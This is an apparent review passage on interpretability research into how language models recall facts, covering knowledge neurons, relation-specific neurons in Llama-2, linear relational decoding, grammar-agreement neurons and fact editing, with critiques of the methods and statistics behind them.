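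Models seem to have default answers. Yoon and colleagues found that when they asked models for an incorrect answer, the models often gave the same one, such as "Paris" for questions about capitals. When the default was the correct answer, and therefore the one to avoid, models were especially likely to give it anyway. If a model has a default sport position, it will be right about every athlete who plays in that position, including those it has learned nothing about. The neurons that promote this position will then have high scores on many prompts.

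The number of answers also matters when we combine prompts. Suppose a neuron that promotes one answer scores 0.6 on prompts with that answer and zero on all others. If a relation has five equally common answers, the neuron's average score is 0.12. If it has a hundred, the average is 0.006, and the neuron may drop out of the top 300. Ranking neurons by average score would therefore leave most of the neurons for individual names out of the list for mothers, but keep the ones for female names in general. Ranking the neurons on each prompt first and averaging afterwards avoids this, but then the list contains different neurons for every prompt.

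### Scoring only the first token

For a mother or father, the first token usually covers only a first name or part of one. A model that predicts "Virginia Woolf" after "The mother of Demi Moore is named" would get the same score as one that predicts "Virginia King". Sport positions can also share a first word, such as "defensive end" and "defensive tackle" in American football, so a neuron that promotes "defensive" can get a high score without distinguishing between the two positions.

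First-token scoring can also underestimate a model's factual knowledge. All four Qwen models score 0% on the years in which American presidents were born or elected. This includes the model with 72 billion parameters, whose training data presumably contains George Washington's year of birth many times. More plausibly, the scoring fails on numbers, perhaps because the tokenizer splits them differently from what the test requires.

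One remedy is to score the whole answer. Yoon and colleagues add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer $a$ to prompt $x$, each conditional on the ones before it:

$$s(a \mid x) = \sum_{k} \log P(a_k \mid x, a_{<k})$$

If a model gives "Virginia" a probability of 0.4 and then "King" 0.9, the full name has a probability of 0.36. If it gives "King" only 0.05, the full name has a probability of 0.02, although the probability of "Virginia" is still 0.4. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* also uses a separate attribution formula for answers of more than one token. Either approach would help most with parents, whose full names are several tokens long, but would also introduce a difficulty, because a model can often predict a father's surname from his child's.

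### Can one linear map decode the relation?

A different way to compare relations is to measure how simple the step from subject to answer is. Hernandez and colleagues took the vector $s$ at the last token of the subject in a middle layer and tried to predict from it the final vector, which the model turns into the next token. For each relation, they used one linear map with a constant added:

$$\mathrm{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b$$

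LRE stands for linear relational embedding. The matrix $W$ is calculated without training on the answers. It is the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that describes how the model's final vector responds to small changes in $s$, averaged over eight examples of the relation. The vector $b$ comes from the same examples. The derivatives underestimate how far the output moves, and the constant $\beta$ corrects for this. Faithfulness is how often the map predicts the same first token as the full model for new subjects.

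In GPT-J, it did so more than 60% of the time for almost half of the 47 relations. For the chief executives of companies, no linear method tested exceeded 6%, even though GPT-J correctly named 69 of them. The relations that worked worst tended to have names of people or companies as answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible names for a model to encode them linearly in a single layer. The answers for father and mother are also people's names, so we expect these relations to be harder to decode than sport position.

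This could affect how the contribution scores divide between attention and MLP layers. Once an attention head's weights over the tokens are computed, it applies a fixed linear map to the vectors it reads. If a linear map can turn an athlete's vector into the position, a few heads could produce the answer, and attention would score high. If no such map works for mothers, MLP layers at the last token may have to contribute more. To test this, one would need to compare the attention and MLP scores for the two relations in the same model, on facts that it predicts with similar confidence.

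The gap may come from salience, meaning how likely the subject alone makes the answer, rather than from the number of possible names. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) favors this explanation. It starts from subjects in a neutral prompt that doesn't mention any relation. A linear readout from these subjects ranks the model's own answer highly for the same relations in which Hernandez and colleagues' method works well. For example, "Demi Moore" might make "actress" likely without any question, but hardly her mother's name, "Virginia". If salience is the reason, the gap between mothers and sport positions would mostly reflect which facts are prominent about the people in the dataset. When a person is famous because of their mother, her name might be as easy to decode as an athlete's position.

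Default answers can also distort this comparison. Suppose 40% of the players in a dataset are midfielders, and both the model and the linear map answer "midfielder" every time. The map would then be 100% faithful without decoding anything about the players. Keeping only the facts that the model gets right doesn't solve this, because the midfielders remain and the map still matches the model on all of them. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) warns that repeated defaults can inflate faithfulness. It also compares relations only within one model, because different models' tokenizers divide answers differently. Within each of four models, however, faithfulness correlated at 0.86 to 0.90 with a separate measure of how well a linear map fits the vectors themselves. Default answers therefore probably don't explain all the differences between relations, though they could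 still inflate the score for a relation like sport position.

### Names take longer to learn

Differences between relations also appear during training. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested the finished version of the open model OLMo-7B and 40 published snapshots from its training. They compared three relations whose answers are people's names (a book's author, a company's chief executive and a film's director) with seven others, most of which have places as answers. The model first reached 80% accuracy on the other seven relations after about 100 billion tokens of training text, and on the three name relations after about 290 billion.

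For names, the correct answer was often among the model's ten most likely tokens well before it was in first place. The model had learned which names were plausible but had trouble ranking them. Hakimi and colleagues think this is because the training text contains many more prominent people than prominent places. They did not test father, mother or sport position, though the same explanation could apply to parents. Their name group also has only 47 facts, so one fact changes its accuracy by about two percentage points.

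The answers differed more in how quickly the model learned them than in which parts of the network were involved. Hakimi and colleagues traced each prediction back through the model and kept the attention heads and MLP layers whose contribution exceeded a threshold. They combined names and the other answers when analysing attention heads because the overall differences were small, although names engaged more heads in layers 10 to 18. Most MLP layers contributed to tokens of every kind throughout training. For names, a few temporarily became specific to certain answers before returning to their general role.

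This suggests that a model can take longer to learn one relation than another and still use largely the same parts for both. The evidence is weak for MLP neurons, because Hakimi and colleagues counted each of the 32 MLP layers as one component. They point out that a layer with thousands of specialised neurons will look general if different neurons are active for different facts. They also used a threshold of 0.9 for MLP layers and 0.1 for attention heads, which may exaggerate the difference between them.

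### The same relation in different words

Prompts for different relations also use different words, and wording alone can change a layer profile. Hernandez and colleagues show this for the sport an athlete plays. With prompts such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of", they could decode the sport from the vector at "Messi" in layers 7 to 17 of GPT-J, but faithfulness fell sharply after that. When they removed the words for the relation and gave examples like "LeBron James basketball" instead, faithfulness kept rising in the later layers.

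Both versions use the same athletes, relation and model, but the token after the athlete's name differs. In the short version, "basketball" comes directly after "James", so the vector at "James" has to predict it. In the longer version, the next word is "plays", and the later layers may replace information about the athlete with information about that word. Two relations could therefore peak in different layers just because one template puts the subject at the end of the prompt and the other puts it at the beginning.

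The order of the subject and relation in the prompt could also affect what the MLP layers at the subject recall. Testing both orders for parents and positions could separate this effect from a real difference between the relations. Using the same athletes for both would remove the difference in fame between the two sets of people. The number of possible answers would still differ, so comparing father with mother would remain fairer than comparing either with position.

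## Are there neurons for a relation rather than for a fact?

A neuron that responds to any question about who someone's mother is could help a model answer all such questions without storing any mother's name. Liu and colleagues looked for such relation-specific neurons in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. They selected neurons by how well their activation separates prompts about one relation from prompts about others, rather than by how much they contribute to the correct answer. They then switched off the top-scoring neurons to see which prompts the models could no longer answer correctly.

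### The search

Six of the twelve relations are about people: father, mother, occupation, instrument, sport and sport position. The others concern companies, products, landmarks and stars. For each relation, Liu and colleagues set aside 50 facts for testing and turned the rest into prompts such as "Demi Moore's mother is named? Answer:". As positive examples, they kept the prompts for which the model's first two tokens matched the answer. As negative examples, they used four times as many random prompts about the other eleven relations.

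Liu and colleagues count each column of the three MLP weight matrices as a neuron, so an ordinary gated neuron counts as two, one for the gate and one for the factor that multiplies it. The third matrix, the down projection, holds the ordinary neurons' output vectors, and each of its columns gives one coordinate of the vector that the whole layer adds to the residual stream. These output coordinates make up about 16% of the 7B model's 835,584 "neurons". All 11,008 ordinary neurons in a layer contribute to each coordinate, so setting one to zero stops the entire layer from writing to it.

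For each neuron, the researchers average its output over all the tokens of a prompt, which gives one number per prompt. They rank the prompts by this number and compute the average precision. If there are $P$ positive prompts and the $j$-th of them from the top has rank $r_j$, this is

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P}\frac{j}{r_j}$$

If two of ten prompts are positive and they rank first and fourth, the average precision is $(1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75$. A perfect neuron scores 1. A neuron that has nothing to do with the relation scores about 0.2, because one prompt in five is positive. The 3,000 neurons with the highest scores count as specific to the relation.

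A neuron that responds only to the question about Demi Moore's mother would rank one positive prompt first and the rest at random, so it would also score about 0.2, and the search can't find such a neuron even if it exists. But a neuron that responds to the word "mother" would score close to 1, since the word appears in every positive prompt and almost no negative ones.

### Where the neurons are and how many they share

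Most of the selected neurons are in the middle layers of both models, except those for the "mother" relation in the 13B model. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model has to process the words of a prompt before it can represent the relation they express. But the average over tokens doesn't show where in the prompt a neuron fires. A neuron that registers the relation at the word "mother" can get the same score as one that acts on it at the last token, although the two would have different roles in recall.

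In the 7B model, father and mother share 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, and occupation and sport position share 297. Two random sets of this size would share about 11:

$$\frac{3{,}000 \times 3{,}000}{835{,}584} \approx 10.8$$

The overlap expected by chance is somewhat higher because the selected neurons cluster in the middle layers. If both sets came entirely from the same ten layers, they would share about 34 neurons by chance, still far fewer than 297.

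Liu and colleagues think the overlap between father and mother may come from the people in the prompts, who are largely the same celebrities. It could also come from neurons that respond to parents in general, since the scoring doesn't rule them out. Suppose the search for father neurons uses 100 prompts about fathers and 400 others, of which 40 are about mothers. A neuron that responds equally to fathers and mothers, and to nothing else, would rank those 140 prompts at the top in mixed order. Its average precision would be about 0.71, far above the 0.2 expected from a random ranking, and it could score just as well in the search for mother neurons.

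Wording is another possible cause. The English prompts for the two relations differ only in the words "father" and "mother". Liu and colleagues suggest that occupation and sport position are similar because a sport is roughly an occupation. But these are the only two of the twelve relations whose questions end in "a", as in "works as a?" and "plays in the position of a?". Neurons that respond to this ending could be on both lists.

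Some relation neurons are also neurons for a kind of subject. Liu and colleagues used the same method to find neurons for eleven kinds of subject, such as companies and landmarks, with prompts like "Lincoln has a" that don't ask about any of the original relations. In the 13B model, the neurons for companies overlapped noticeably with those for the relation between a company and its chief executive, and the neurons for landmarks with those for the relation between a landmark and its continent. Most neurons, however, were identified only for relations or only for kinds of subject, and the neurons for people overlapped little with those for the relation between a person and their mother.

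Some relations can still be confused with the kind of subject they apply to. Only the prompts about constellations have stars as subjects, so a neuron that responds to the names of stars would pass as a neuron for the constellation relation. This confusion is less likely for the father and mother relations, because a neuron that responds to Demi Moore's name is active for both.

Which relations share neurons varies between models. In the 13B model, several relations that involve a location, such as a company's headquarters, a landmark's country and a star's constellation, share many neurons. The 7B model doesn't show this, although Meta trained both on the same data. An overlap in one model may therefore reflect how that model developed rather than how similar the relations are.

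### Switching the neurons off

Liu and colleagues tested the selected neurons by setting the neurons' outputs to zero and asking each model about the 50 facts they had set aside. None of the subjects had appeared in the search for that relation. Accuracy fell notably for most relations in both models, though it reached zero only for the countries of landmarks in the 13B model. Switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference on average over ten draws.

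The new subjects rule out the possibility that the neurons encode the particular people used in the search. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the relation itself, arguing that the two sets of prompts share no entities. But a relation like sport position has so few answers that most of them must occur in both sets. Part of the drop could therefore come from neurons that promote an answer such as "midfielder". The two sets also use the same templates, so part of it could come from neurons that respond to a particular wording.

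To test whether the neurons depend on wording, the researchers translated the test prompts into German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese and switched off the neurons they had found with English prompts. For most relations, the 7B model's accuracy fell in nearly all the languages. So the neurons can't just respond to English words, though some may respond to "Mutter" as well as "mother". The results for the 13B model were similar, with exceptions. Without its neurons for the countries of landmarks, it got every English question about that relation wrong but could still answer in German.

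Random neurons are again a weak control, because they are spread over all the layers. A random set of 3,000 has about 94 neurons in each layer. If most of the selected neurons lie in ten layers, those layers lose about three times as many, and the damage may be greater just because it is concentrated. Neurons selected for another relation are a better comparison, because they also lie mostly in the middle layers. In the 7B model, switching off up to about 3,000 neurons selected for one relation barely changed the average accuracy on other relations. This is the best evidence in the paper that the neurons are specific, although there were large effects between some pairs of relations.

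Liu and colleagues also varied the number of neurons they switched off, from 10 to 50,000. For constellations, switching off just 50 lowered the 7B model's accuracy from 80% to 50%, and the drop for instruments was similar. For occupations, the model still got about 20% right with 50,000 switched off. The researchers suspect that relations with fewer different answers depend on fewer neurons. That would make sense if many of the selected neurons promote particular answers, since fewer answers would then require fewer neurons. Switching off 50,000 neurons can also damage other relations. When those neurons were selected for company headquarters, accuracy on all twelve relations fell close to zero.

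The results also depend on which signal is used to select neurons. When Liu and colleagues selected 3,000 neurons from the gates alone, the results were similar to those for the whole MLP layer. When they selected only from the second factors, switching the neurons off had little effect on most relations. Setting either factor to zero makes the product zero, so both interventions switch off an ordinary neuron completely, and the difference must come from which neurons the search picks. The second factor may be a poor guide to the neurons the model uses because a high value makes little difference if the gate is nearly closed, whereas a high gate value means that the neuron is open.

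### Harm and help to other relations

To compare relations, Liu and colleagues divide the loss in accuracy by the original accuracy. For relation $r_i$, after switching off the neurons for relation $r_j$, the accuracy drop is

$$\frac{\mathrm{acc}_{r_i}^{\text{original}} - \mathrm{acc}_{r_i}^{\text{without } r_j}}{\mathrm{acc}_{r_i}^{\text{original}}}$$

A negative value means that the model improved.

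In both models, switching off the neurons for which sport a person plays considerably impairs recall of the person's position, but switching off the neurons for position does not have a large effect on recall of the sport. Liu and colleagues think the model has to identify the sport before it can work out the position. The neurons shared by the two lists can't explain this asymmetry by themselves, because both interventions switch them off. The neurons that aren't shared may make the difference, or position may depend more heavily on the shared ones. The sport may also be easier to recall, so that the model can still name it after more damage.

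Switching off the father neurons also lowers accuracy on mothers, which is unsurprising because the two lists share 2,053 neurons in the 7B model. More surprisingly, switching off the neurons for constellations affects answers about which continent a landmark is on, in both models. Liu and colleagues suggest that both relations involve location. They also warn that switching off one relation's neurons doesn't always do much harm to another relation, even when their lists overlap heavily.

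Switching off the neurons for one relation can improve a model's accuracy on another. In the 7B model, accuracy on questions about people's mothers rises when the researchers switch off the neurons for any of five other relations, most of them not closely related. Switching off the neurons for chief executives slightly improves answers about company headquarters in both models. The neurons for the countries of landmarks interfere with answers about the landmarks' continents in the 7B model but help with them in the 13B model. Liu and colleagues take these gains as evidence that neurons for one relation can interfere with a model's answers about another.

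That may be true, but the gains are weaker evidence than the losses. Each relation has only 50 test questions, so one answer changes its accuracy by two percentage points. Dividing by the original accuracy makes small changes look larger where the model did badly. If it got 10 of the 50 right, two more correct answers would count as a 20% improvement. Twelve relations also give 132 pairs to examine, and a few would improve by chance.

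### Does the damage add up?

A model usually still recalls some of the facts for a relation after 3,000 of its neurons for that relation are switched off. Liu and colleagues propose that the effect is cumulative, so that switching off more neurons makes the model lose more facts. Alternatively, each fact could depend on a few neurons and disappear when the growing set includes them. To test between these explanations, they took the facts that the 7B model could recall without the top 1,000 neurons but not without the top 3,000. They then switched off only the 2,000 neurons in the top 3,000 that were outside the top 1,000.

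| Relation | Facts lost between 1,000 and 3,000 neurons | Also lost without the 2,000 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sport position | 20 | 11 |
| Constellation | 14 | 0 |
| Maker of a product | 9 | 2 |
| Occupation | 8 | 1 |
| Sport | 8 | 0 |
| Mother | 7 | 5 |
| Father | 6 | 2 |
| All twelve relations | 103 | 25 |

Of the 103 facts, 78 survived the loss of either group but not of both, which supports the cumulative account. Mother and sport position are exceptions. For these relations, losing the 2,000 neurons alone removed 16 of the 27 facts, even though these neurons separate the relation from others less well than the top 1,000 do. Each relation has few facts, so the difference between mother (5 of 7) and father (2 of 6) could easily be chance.

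A cumulative effect can arise without backup neurons that take over when others fail. Suppose the correct answer leads its closest competitor by 3 logits, and each of two groups of neurons adds 2 logits to that lead. Removing one group leaves a lead of 1, so the model still answers correctly, but removing both puts the correct answer 1 logit behind. The model would then keep answering correctly for the facts with the largest leads.

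Data on how often facts appear in text fits this picture. Meta hasn't released Llama-2's training data, so Liu and colleagues counted the documents that mention both a fact's subject and its answer in Dolma, an open collection of three trillion tokens. In nine of the twelve relations, the facts the 7B model still recalled without 3,000 of its neurons were more common on average than the facts it lost. The same was true of the 13B model in nine of eleven relations; in the twelfth, the countries of landmarks, it recalled no facts. The difference was statistically significant in the 13B model (p = 0.03) but not in the 7B model (p = 0.11).

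Liu and colleagues reported all these figures in February 2025 and revised the paper in October. In the February abstract, they describe the cumulative effect as the model losing more facts when more neurons are switched off. In the published version, they conclude that several neurons jointly process the facts of a relation and that no single neuron fully encodes a fact. The February experiments don't establish this stronger claim, because the smallest group of neurons they switched off had ten, and the search would have missed any neuron that responds to only one fact.

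### A second look at the method

Three of the researchers later re-examined the method with a new co-author in *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (Hirlimann, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026), presented at an interpretability workshop. They reported that the number of relevant neurons varies between relations. A fixed cutoff of 3,000 is therefore hard to defend. It may add thousands of irrelevant neurons for constellations, where 50 already have a large effect, and miss many of the relevant ones for occupations. A cutoff that is too high for two relations could also inflate the overlap between their neurons.

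They also found that the results depend on which internal signal is used, as the difference between gates and second factors suggested. Two studies that both report "neurons for mothers" may therefore have selected different parts of the network. This limits how far we can compare the 2,053 shared neurons with counts from methods that treat a gated neuron as one unit.

Hirlimann and colleagues conclude that the entanglement between relations is structural and doesn't result from shared subjects, the explanation Liu and colleagues had suggested for the overlap between father and mother. If so, father and mother would share neurons even if the prompts were about different people. Ruling out shared subjects doesn't by itself rule out shared wording, though, and "structural" could mean several things, such as a common representation of parents or a common set of neurons that promote first names.

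The relations in a dataset may also fail to match the categories a model uses. The link between a product and its maker was one of the least sensitive relations in the earlier experiments. Hirlimann and colleagues attribute this to the variety of products in the category, based on what they call a preliminary investigation. When they looked only at cars and their makers, switching off the neurons had a substantially stronger effect. A weak result for a relation may therefore mean that the model treats it as several relations. The same could apply to sport position, which covers both quarterbacks and midfielders.

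### Raising every possible answer at once

The experiments with relation-specific neurons show which neurons respond to a relation and how much the answers depend on them, but not what these neurons contribute to the prediction. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied that contribution with direct logit attribution, mainly in the open model Pythia-2.8b. They wrote prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" and kept those for which the correct answer was among the model's top ten tokens. For each prompt they also tracked two other groups of tokens, one of other things associated with the subject, such as "Rome", and one of other possible answers to the question, such as "Spain".

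They found that the model adds up separate contributions that each favour the correct answer along with some wrong ones. An invented example shows how this can work:

| Source of the push | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject (Colosseum) | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Relation (country) | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Total | +4 | +2 | +2 |

If these were the only three tokens and all started at zero, the subject's push alone would leave "Italy" and "Rome" tied at 47% probability. With both pushes, "Italy" would get 79%. No single part of the network has to look up the combination of the Colosseum and its country.

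Much of this happens in attention. Because a head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it reads, Chughtai and colleagues could split its attribution between the subject's tokens and the relation's. They call a head a subject head if its attribution from the subject is more than ten times that from the relation, a relation head if the ratio is reversed, and a mixed head if it falls in between. Subject heads often promote facts about the subject that are unrelated to the relation in the prompt. For example, on "Michael Jordan is from the country of", at least one still promotes "basketball". Relation heads promote many possible answers regardless of the subject.

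The MLP layers at the last token behave like relation heads. Their combined output raised many answers that fit the relation, but raised the correct one less than the others. On prompts about which sport an athlete plays, the layers pushed some sports more than others, but by nearly the same amounts for every athlete. Such a push accounts for the part of a contribution score that raises the answer to the level of a guess. An MLP layer can therefore score highly at the last token without adding any information about the athlete.

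However, the finding concerns the sum over all MLP layers, and Chughtai and colleagues expect single neurons to promote much narrower groups of words. They also say they studied only part of what the MLP layers do. They looked only at the last token, so the result doesn't conflict with evidence that earlier MLP layers add facts about the subject at its own position. Their dataset is small. They found similar mechanisms in other models, including GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

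The additive account could also explain the gains that Liu and colleagues observed. If neurons for sport promote sports even when the question is about someone's mother, switching them off removes competitors to the correct name. It is still unclear whether the neurons that best separate relations also promote those relations' answers, because the two studies used different models and selected components in different ways. A direct test would be to check which tokens the selected neurons' output vectors favour. Another would be to examine the wrong answers after ablation. If the neurons promote a relation's possible answers in general, a model without them should tend to answer "Rome" when asked for the Colosseum's country, whereas if they help it retrieve the particular fact, it should more often name the wrong country.

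## Are the high-scoring neurons specific to facts?

If the search for knowledge neurons also found neurons for predictions that involve no facts, a high attribution score would be weak evidence that a neuron stores a fact. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* by applying Dai and colleagues' procedure to grammatical agreement, such as the choice of "those" over "that" before "horses".

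### The same search on grammar

Niu and colleagues took their sentences from BLiMP, a collection of English minimal pairs. Each pair has a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differs from it in a single feature, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". They used three kinds of agreement: between a determiner and its noun, between a subject and its verb, and between a pronoun such as "herself" and the person it refers to. They searched BERT, the smallest GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B. GPT-2 and Llama-2 process text only from left to right, so they can't use a later noun to predict the determiner before it, and the researchers used those tests only on BERT.

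The researchers paired "this", "that", "these" and "those" with nouns to make 283 combinations, and put each combination into 1,000 sentences. For each one, they kept the neurons that scored highly in a large enough share of the sentences, as Dai and colleagues had done with different wordings of a fact. One neuron was kept for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of those with "that" (an appendix gives 88% and 81%). Another was kept for every combination with "these" or "those". The first neuron was never kept for a plural combination, nor the second for a singular one.

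Setting the plural neuron to zero also lowered the probability of plural words that the search had not used, such as "two" and "several", and raised the probability of most singular ones. But it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. The neuron could instead represent the idea of several things, which would also explain the effect on "scattered". Either way, the search found a neuron that is unrelated to any particular fact.

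### How concentrated are the neurons?

To compare grammar with the facts in PARAREL, Niu and colleagues used three measures. They counted the neurons that passed in at least 70% of the prompts, and recorded the share they had to require to end up with two to five neurons. They also measured how similar the attribution scores were across prompts. For this, they scaled each prompt's list of scores to length 1, made the lists the columns of a matrix and took its largest singular value $\sigma_1$. With $n$ prompts, the similarity is

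$$R^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - 1}{n - 1}$$

It is 1 if all the lists are the same and 0 if no two of them have a neuron in common. These are the ranges for determiner-noun agreement and for the factual relations:

| Model | Prompts | Neurons passing at 70% | Final share required | Similarity $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Grammar | 1.9–9.8 | 62–78% | 0.55–0.67 |
| BERT | Facts | 0.2–29.0 | 52–96% | 0.21–0.87 |
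| GPT-2 | Grammar | 0.1–1.3 | 45–62% | 0.15–0.24 |
| GPT-2 | Facts | 1.5–42.1 | 65–95% | 0.27–0.76 |
| Llama-2-7B | Grammar | 3.4–4.9 | 44–48% | 0.24–0.48 |
| Llama-2-7B | Facts | 0.04–18.1 | 36–80% | 0.16–0.80 |

In BERT, the values for grammar fall within the range for facts, and both kinds of neuron lie mostly in the topmost layers. Niu and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism may handle both. But the range for facts is so wide that many other tasks would probably fall within it. In GPT-2, the two ranges don't overlap on any of the three measures, and grammar is less concentrated than facts. Depth also differs in GPT-2. In one test, 11 of the 14 neurons for singular nouns are in the first layer.

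The published values for single relations also look unreliable. For BERT and GPT-2, the neuron counts in the list of relations appear in the order they would have if sorted as text, with 10.5 between 1.5 and 2.0. The counts are probably listed next to the wrong relations, which would not affect the ranges.

### Does the same search find the same mechanism?

Even a close match would not show that facts and grammar share a mechanism. Neurons near the output can act directly on the next word, so a search at the position of the answer may favour late layers for any kind of prediction. Niu and colleagues also compared the number and location of the neurons, but did not check whether the same neurons served both purposes.

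Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared the components that different tasks use. In five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they looked for the smallest set of connections between attention heads and MLP layers that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance on each task. Five tasks tested grammar and vocabulary, and five tested other abilities, such as naming a country's capital. To measure the overlap between two sets, they divided the number of connections in both sets by the number in at least one of them. For example, two sets of 100 connections that share 20 have an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11.

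That was also the median for a grammar or vocabulary task paired with one of the others. The median for two grammar or vocabulary tasks was only slightly higher, at 0.15. By this measure, recalling a capital and choosing a verb form use mostly different connections, but so do two grammar tasks. However, a set of connections for one grammar or vocabulary task performed other such tasks better than it performed the remaining ones. Hanna and colleagues treated each MLP layer as one component, so their results don't show whether two tasks use the same neurons within a layer.

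In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) examined smaller units in seven open models and found that different kinds of agreement, such as subject-verb and determiner-noun, depend on overlapping sets of units. Agreement therefore seems to have some mechanisms of its own, which is hard to reconcile with a single mechanism for all word choices. However, the researchers compared grammatical phenomena with each other and not with facts.

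### Large shifts in probability, few changed answers

Zeroing the number neurons had a large effect on word probabilities. On their conference poster, Niu and colleagues report changes of +316% for "this", +208% for "that", −124% for "these" and −158% for "those", apparently from zeroing the plural neuron. Two of the decreases exceed 100% because they divide each change by the smaller of the probabilities before and after zeroing. "This" became about four times as likely and "that" about three times, while the probability of "these" fell by about 55% and that of "those" by about 61%.

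BERT nevertheless continued to prefer the correct determiner in nearly all the sentences:

| Determiner-noun test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Regular nouns | 100% | 94.8% |
| Irregular nouns | 99.5% | 96.9% |
| With an adjective | 97.1% | 94.4% |
| With an adjective, irregular nouns | 97.4% | 95.4% |

Suppose "those" starts at a probability of 10% and "that" at 1%. After the changes above, "those" would fall to 3.9% and "that" would rise to 3.1%, so the correct word would still be more likely. The neurons influence the choice, but the rest of the model usually determines it. Zeroing the neurons for subject-verb agreement had less effect in Llama-2-7B than in GPT-2. Niu and colleagues attribute this to each neuron mattering less in a larger model.

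Facts show the same pattern. When Dai and colleagues zeroed a fact's neurons, the correct answer kept most of its probability. Niu and colleagues also cite an evaluation by Yunzhi Yao and colleagues (2023) that used the facts in CounterFact. In that evaluation, editing knowledge neurons installed a new answer in 1.7% of cases in GPT-J and 47.9% in T5-XL.

The grammar results refute the idea that this search picks out a special store for facts, since it can also find a small group of high-scoring neurons in the top layers for the word "those". They do not refute the finding that zeroing such neurons makes a correct factual answer less likely. They also leave open whether some neurons store facts, because a search that finds grammar neurons on grammar prompts could still find fact neurons on factual prompts.

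### Synonyms and reversed facts

Niu and colleagues also asked whether editing a fact in the MLP weights changes what the model actually knows. They used rank-one editing, Meng and colleagues' method for overwriting a fact in one MLP layer. They argue that a model that has really learned the new fact should also express it with a synonym and in the reverse direction.

For the synonym test, they edited a person's field of work and then asked the model for the person's occupation. After an edit from "Anaxagoras works in the field of philosophy" to "linguistics", the model should assign "linguist" a higher probability than "philosopher" after "Anaxagoras is a". They tested 568 such cases. For the symmetry test, they edited facts about capitals. After an edit to "The capital of Canada is Rome", the model should continue "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada" and not "Italy". They tested 703 edits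 of this kind and 234 in the other direction, such as "Ottawa is the capital of Italy".

| Edited fact | Model | Success on the edited prompt | Success on the related prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field of work | GPT-2 XL | 99.8% | 52.4% |
| Field of work | Llama-2-7B | 100% | 58.4% |
| Capital of a country | GPT-2 XL | 99.8% | 25.2% |
| Capital of a country | Llama-2-7B | 100% | 33.6% |
| Country of a capital | GPT-2 XL | 96.4% | 23.7% |
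| Country of a capital | Llama-2-7B | 100% | 33.4% |

The synonym test compares only two words, but a score of 50% doesn't reflect chance, because before the edit the model would usually favour "philosopher". About half of the edits therefore carried over. Others failed when the wording changed slightly. After an edit made GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for tooth pain.

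The symmetry test is harder to pass because the edit about Canada doesn't remove what the model has learned about Rome and Italy, so the new association has to outweigh the old one. Models may also learn the two directions of a fact separately, as Meng and colleagues' example of the Space Needle suggests. In that case, the low scores would show that the weights hold a one-way association rather than none.

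Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. This is partly a dispute about what "knowledge" means. Making "Virginia" more likely after one particular phrase does not amount to knowing who Demi Moore's mother is in any demanding sense, but the weights of a neuron that does this could still store part of what the model needs to answer. The two tests also don't apply directly to high-scoring neurons, because rank-one editing changes a whole weight matrix in a middle layer.

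Meng and colleagues justified editing that layer with causal tracing, which showed that for facts, MLP layers matter early and attention layers matter late. This result held up on average when Niu and colleagues repeated it, though with a weaker second effect of the MLP layers late in the network. In tests of grammar in GPT-2 XL, the same separation did not appear for determiner-noun agreement. For subject-verb agreement, the MLP layers mattered most in layers 30 to 35, above the peak for attention at about layer 25. The separation is therefore not a general feature of how the model chooses words.

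### A general-purpose group in GPT-2's last layer

Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, tested whether the same neurons score highly for unrelated facts. He studied the last of the 12 MLP layers in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 Small. He used the neurons' activity on Wikipedia text to identify 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons as a general-purpose group. Seven of them are active on most ordinary text. The other 20 include five that almost always fire together and promote common words such as "the" and "in".

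Balogh then computed integrated gradients in this layer for 20 factual prompts and took the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each. On average, 7.3 of the 20 belonged to the group, whereas a random selection would include 0.18. That is about 41 times as many, although Balogh reports 36.5. He points out that the excess would be smaller if the group were compared with equally influential neurons. Stronger evidence comes from eight neurons in the group that were each in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts, so they can't be specific to one fact.

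Four of those eight neurons also appear in Niu and colleagues' lists for grammar in the same model. Three are listed for masculine pronouns such as "himself", and one for singular verbs. Neither paper makes this comparison, but shared neurons are more direct evidence of overlap than similar numbers of neurons in similar layers.

When Balogh set the top 20 neurons to zero, the probability of the correct answer rose by 8 percentage points on average. It rose for 17 of the 20 prompts and fell clearly for only one. He concludes that these neurons steer the model towards common words and that the fact comes through attention. He also copied the activations of the top neurons from a prompt about one country's capital to a prompt about another's, but the answer did not transfer in any of the five attempts.

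The rise in probability is surprising, because removing neurons with high positive attribution scores should lower it. Balogh may have ranked the neurons by the absolute size of their scores, which would include some that work strongly against the answer. He does not say whether he did. If he did, the experiment would not test the knowledge neurons of Dai and colleagues, who select only neurons with high positive scores. On average, about 13 of the 20 neurons lie outside the general-purpose group, so the rise can't be attributed to that group alone.

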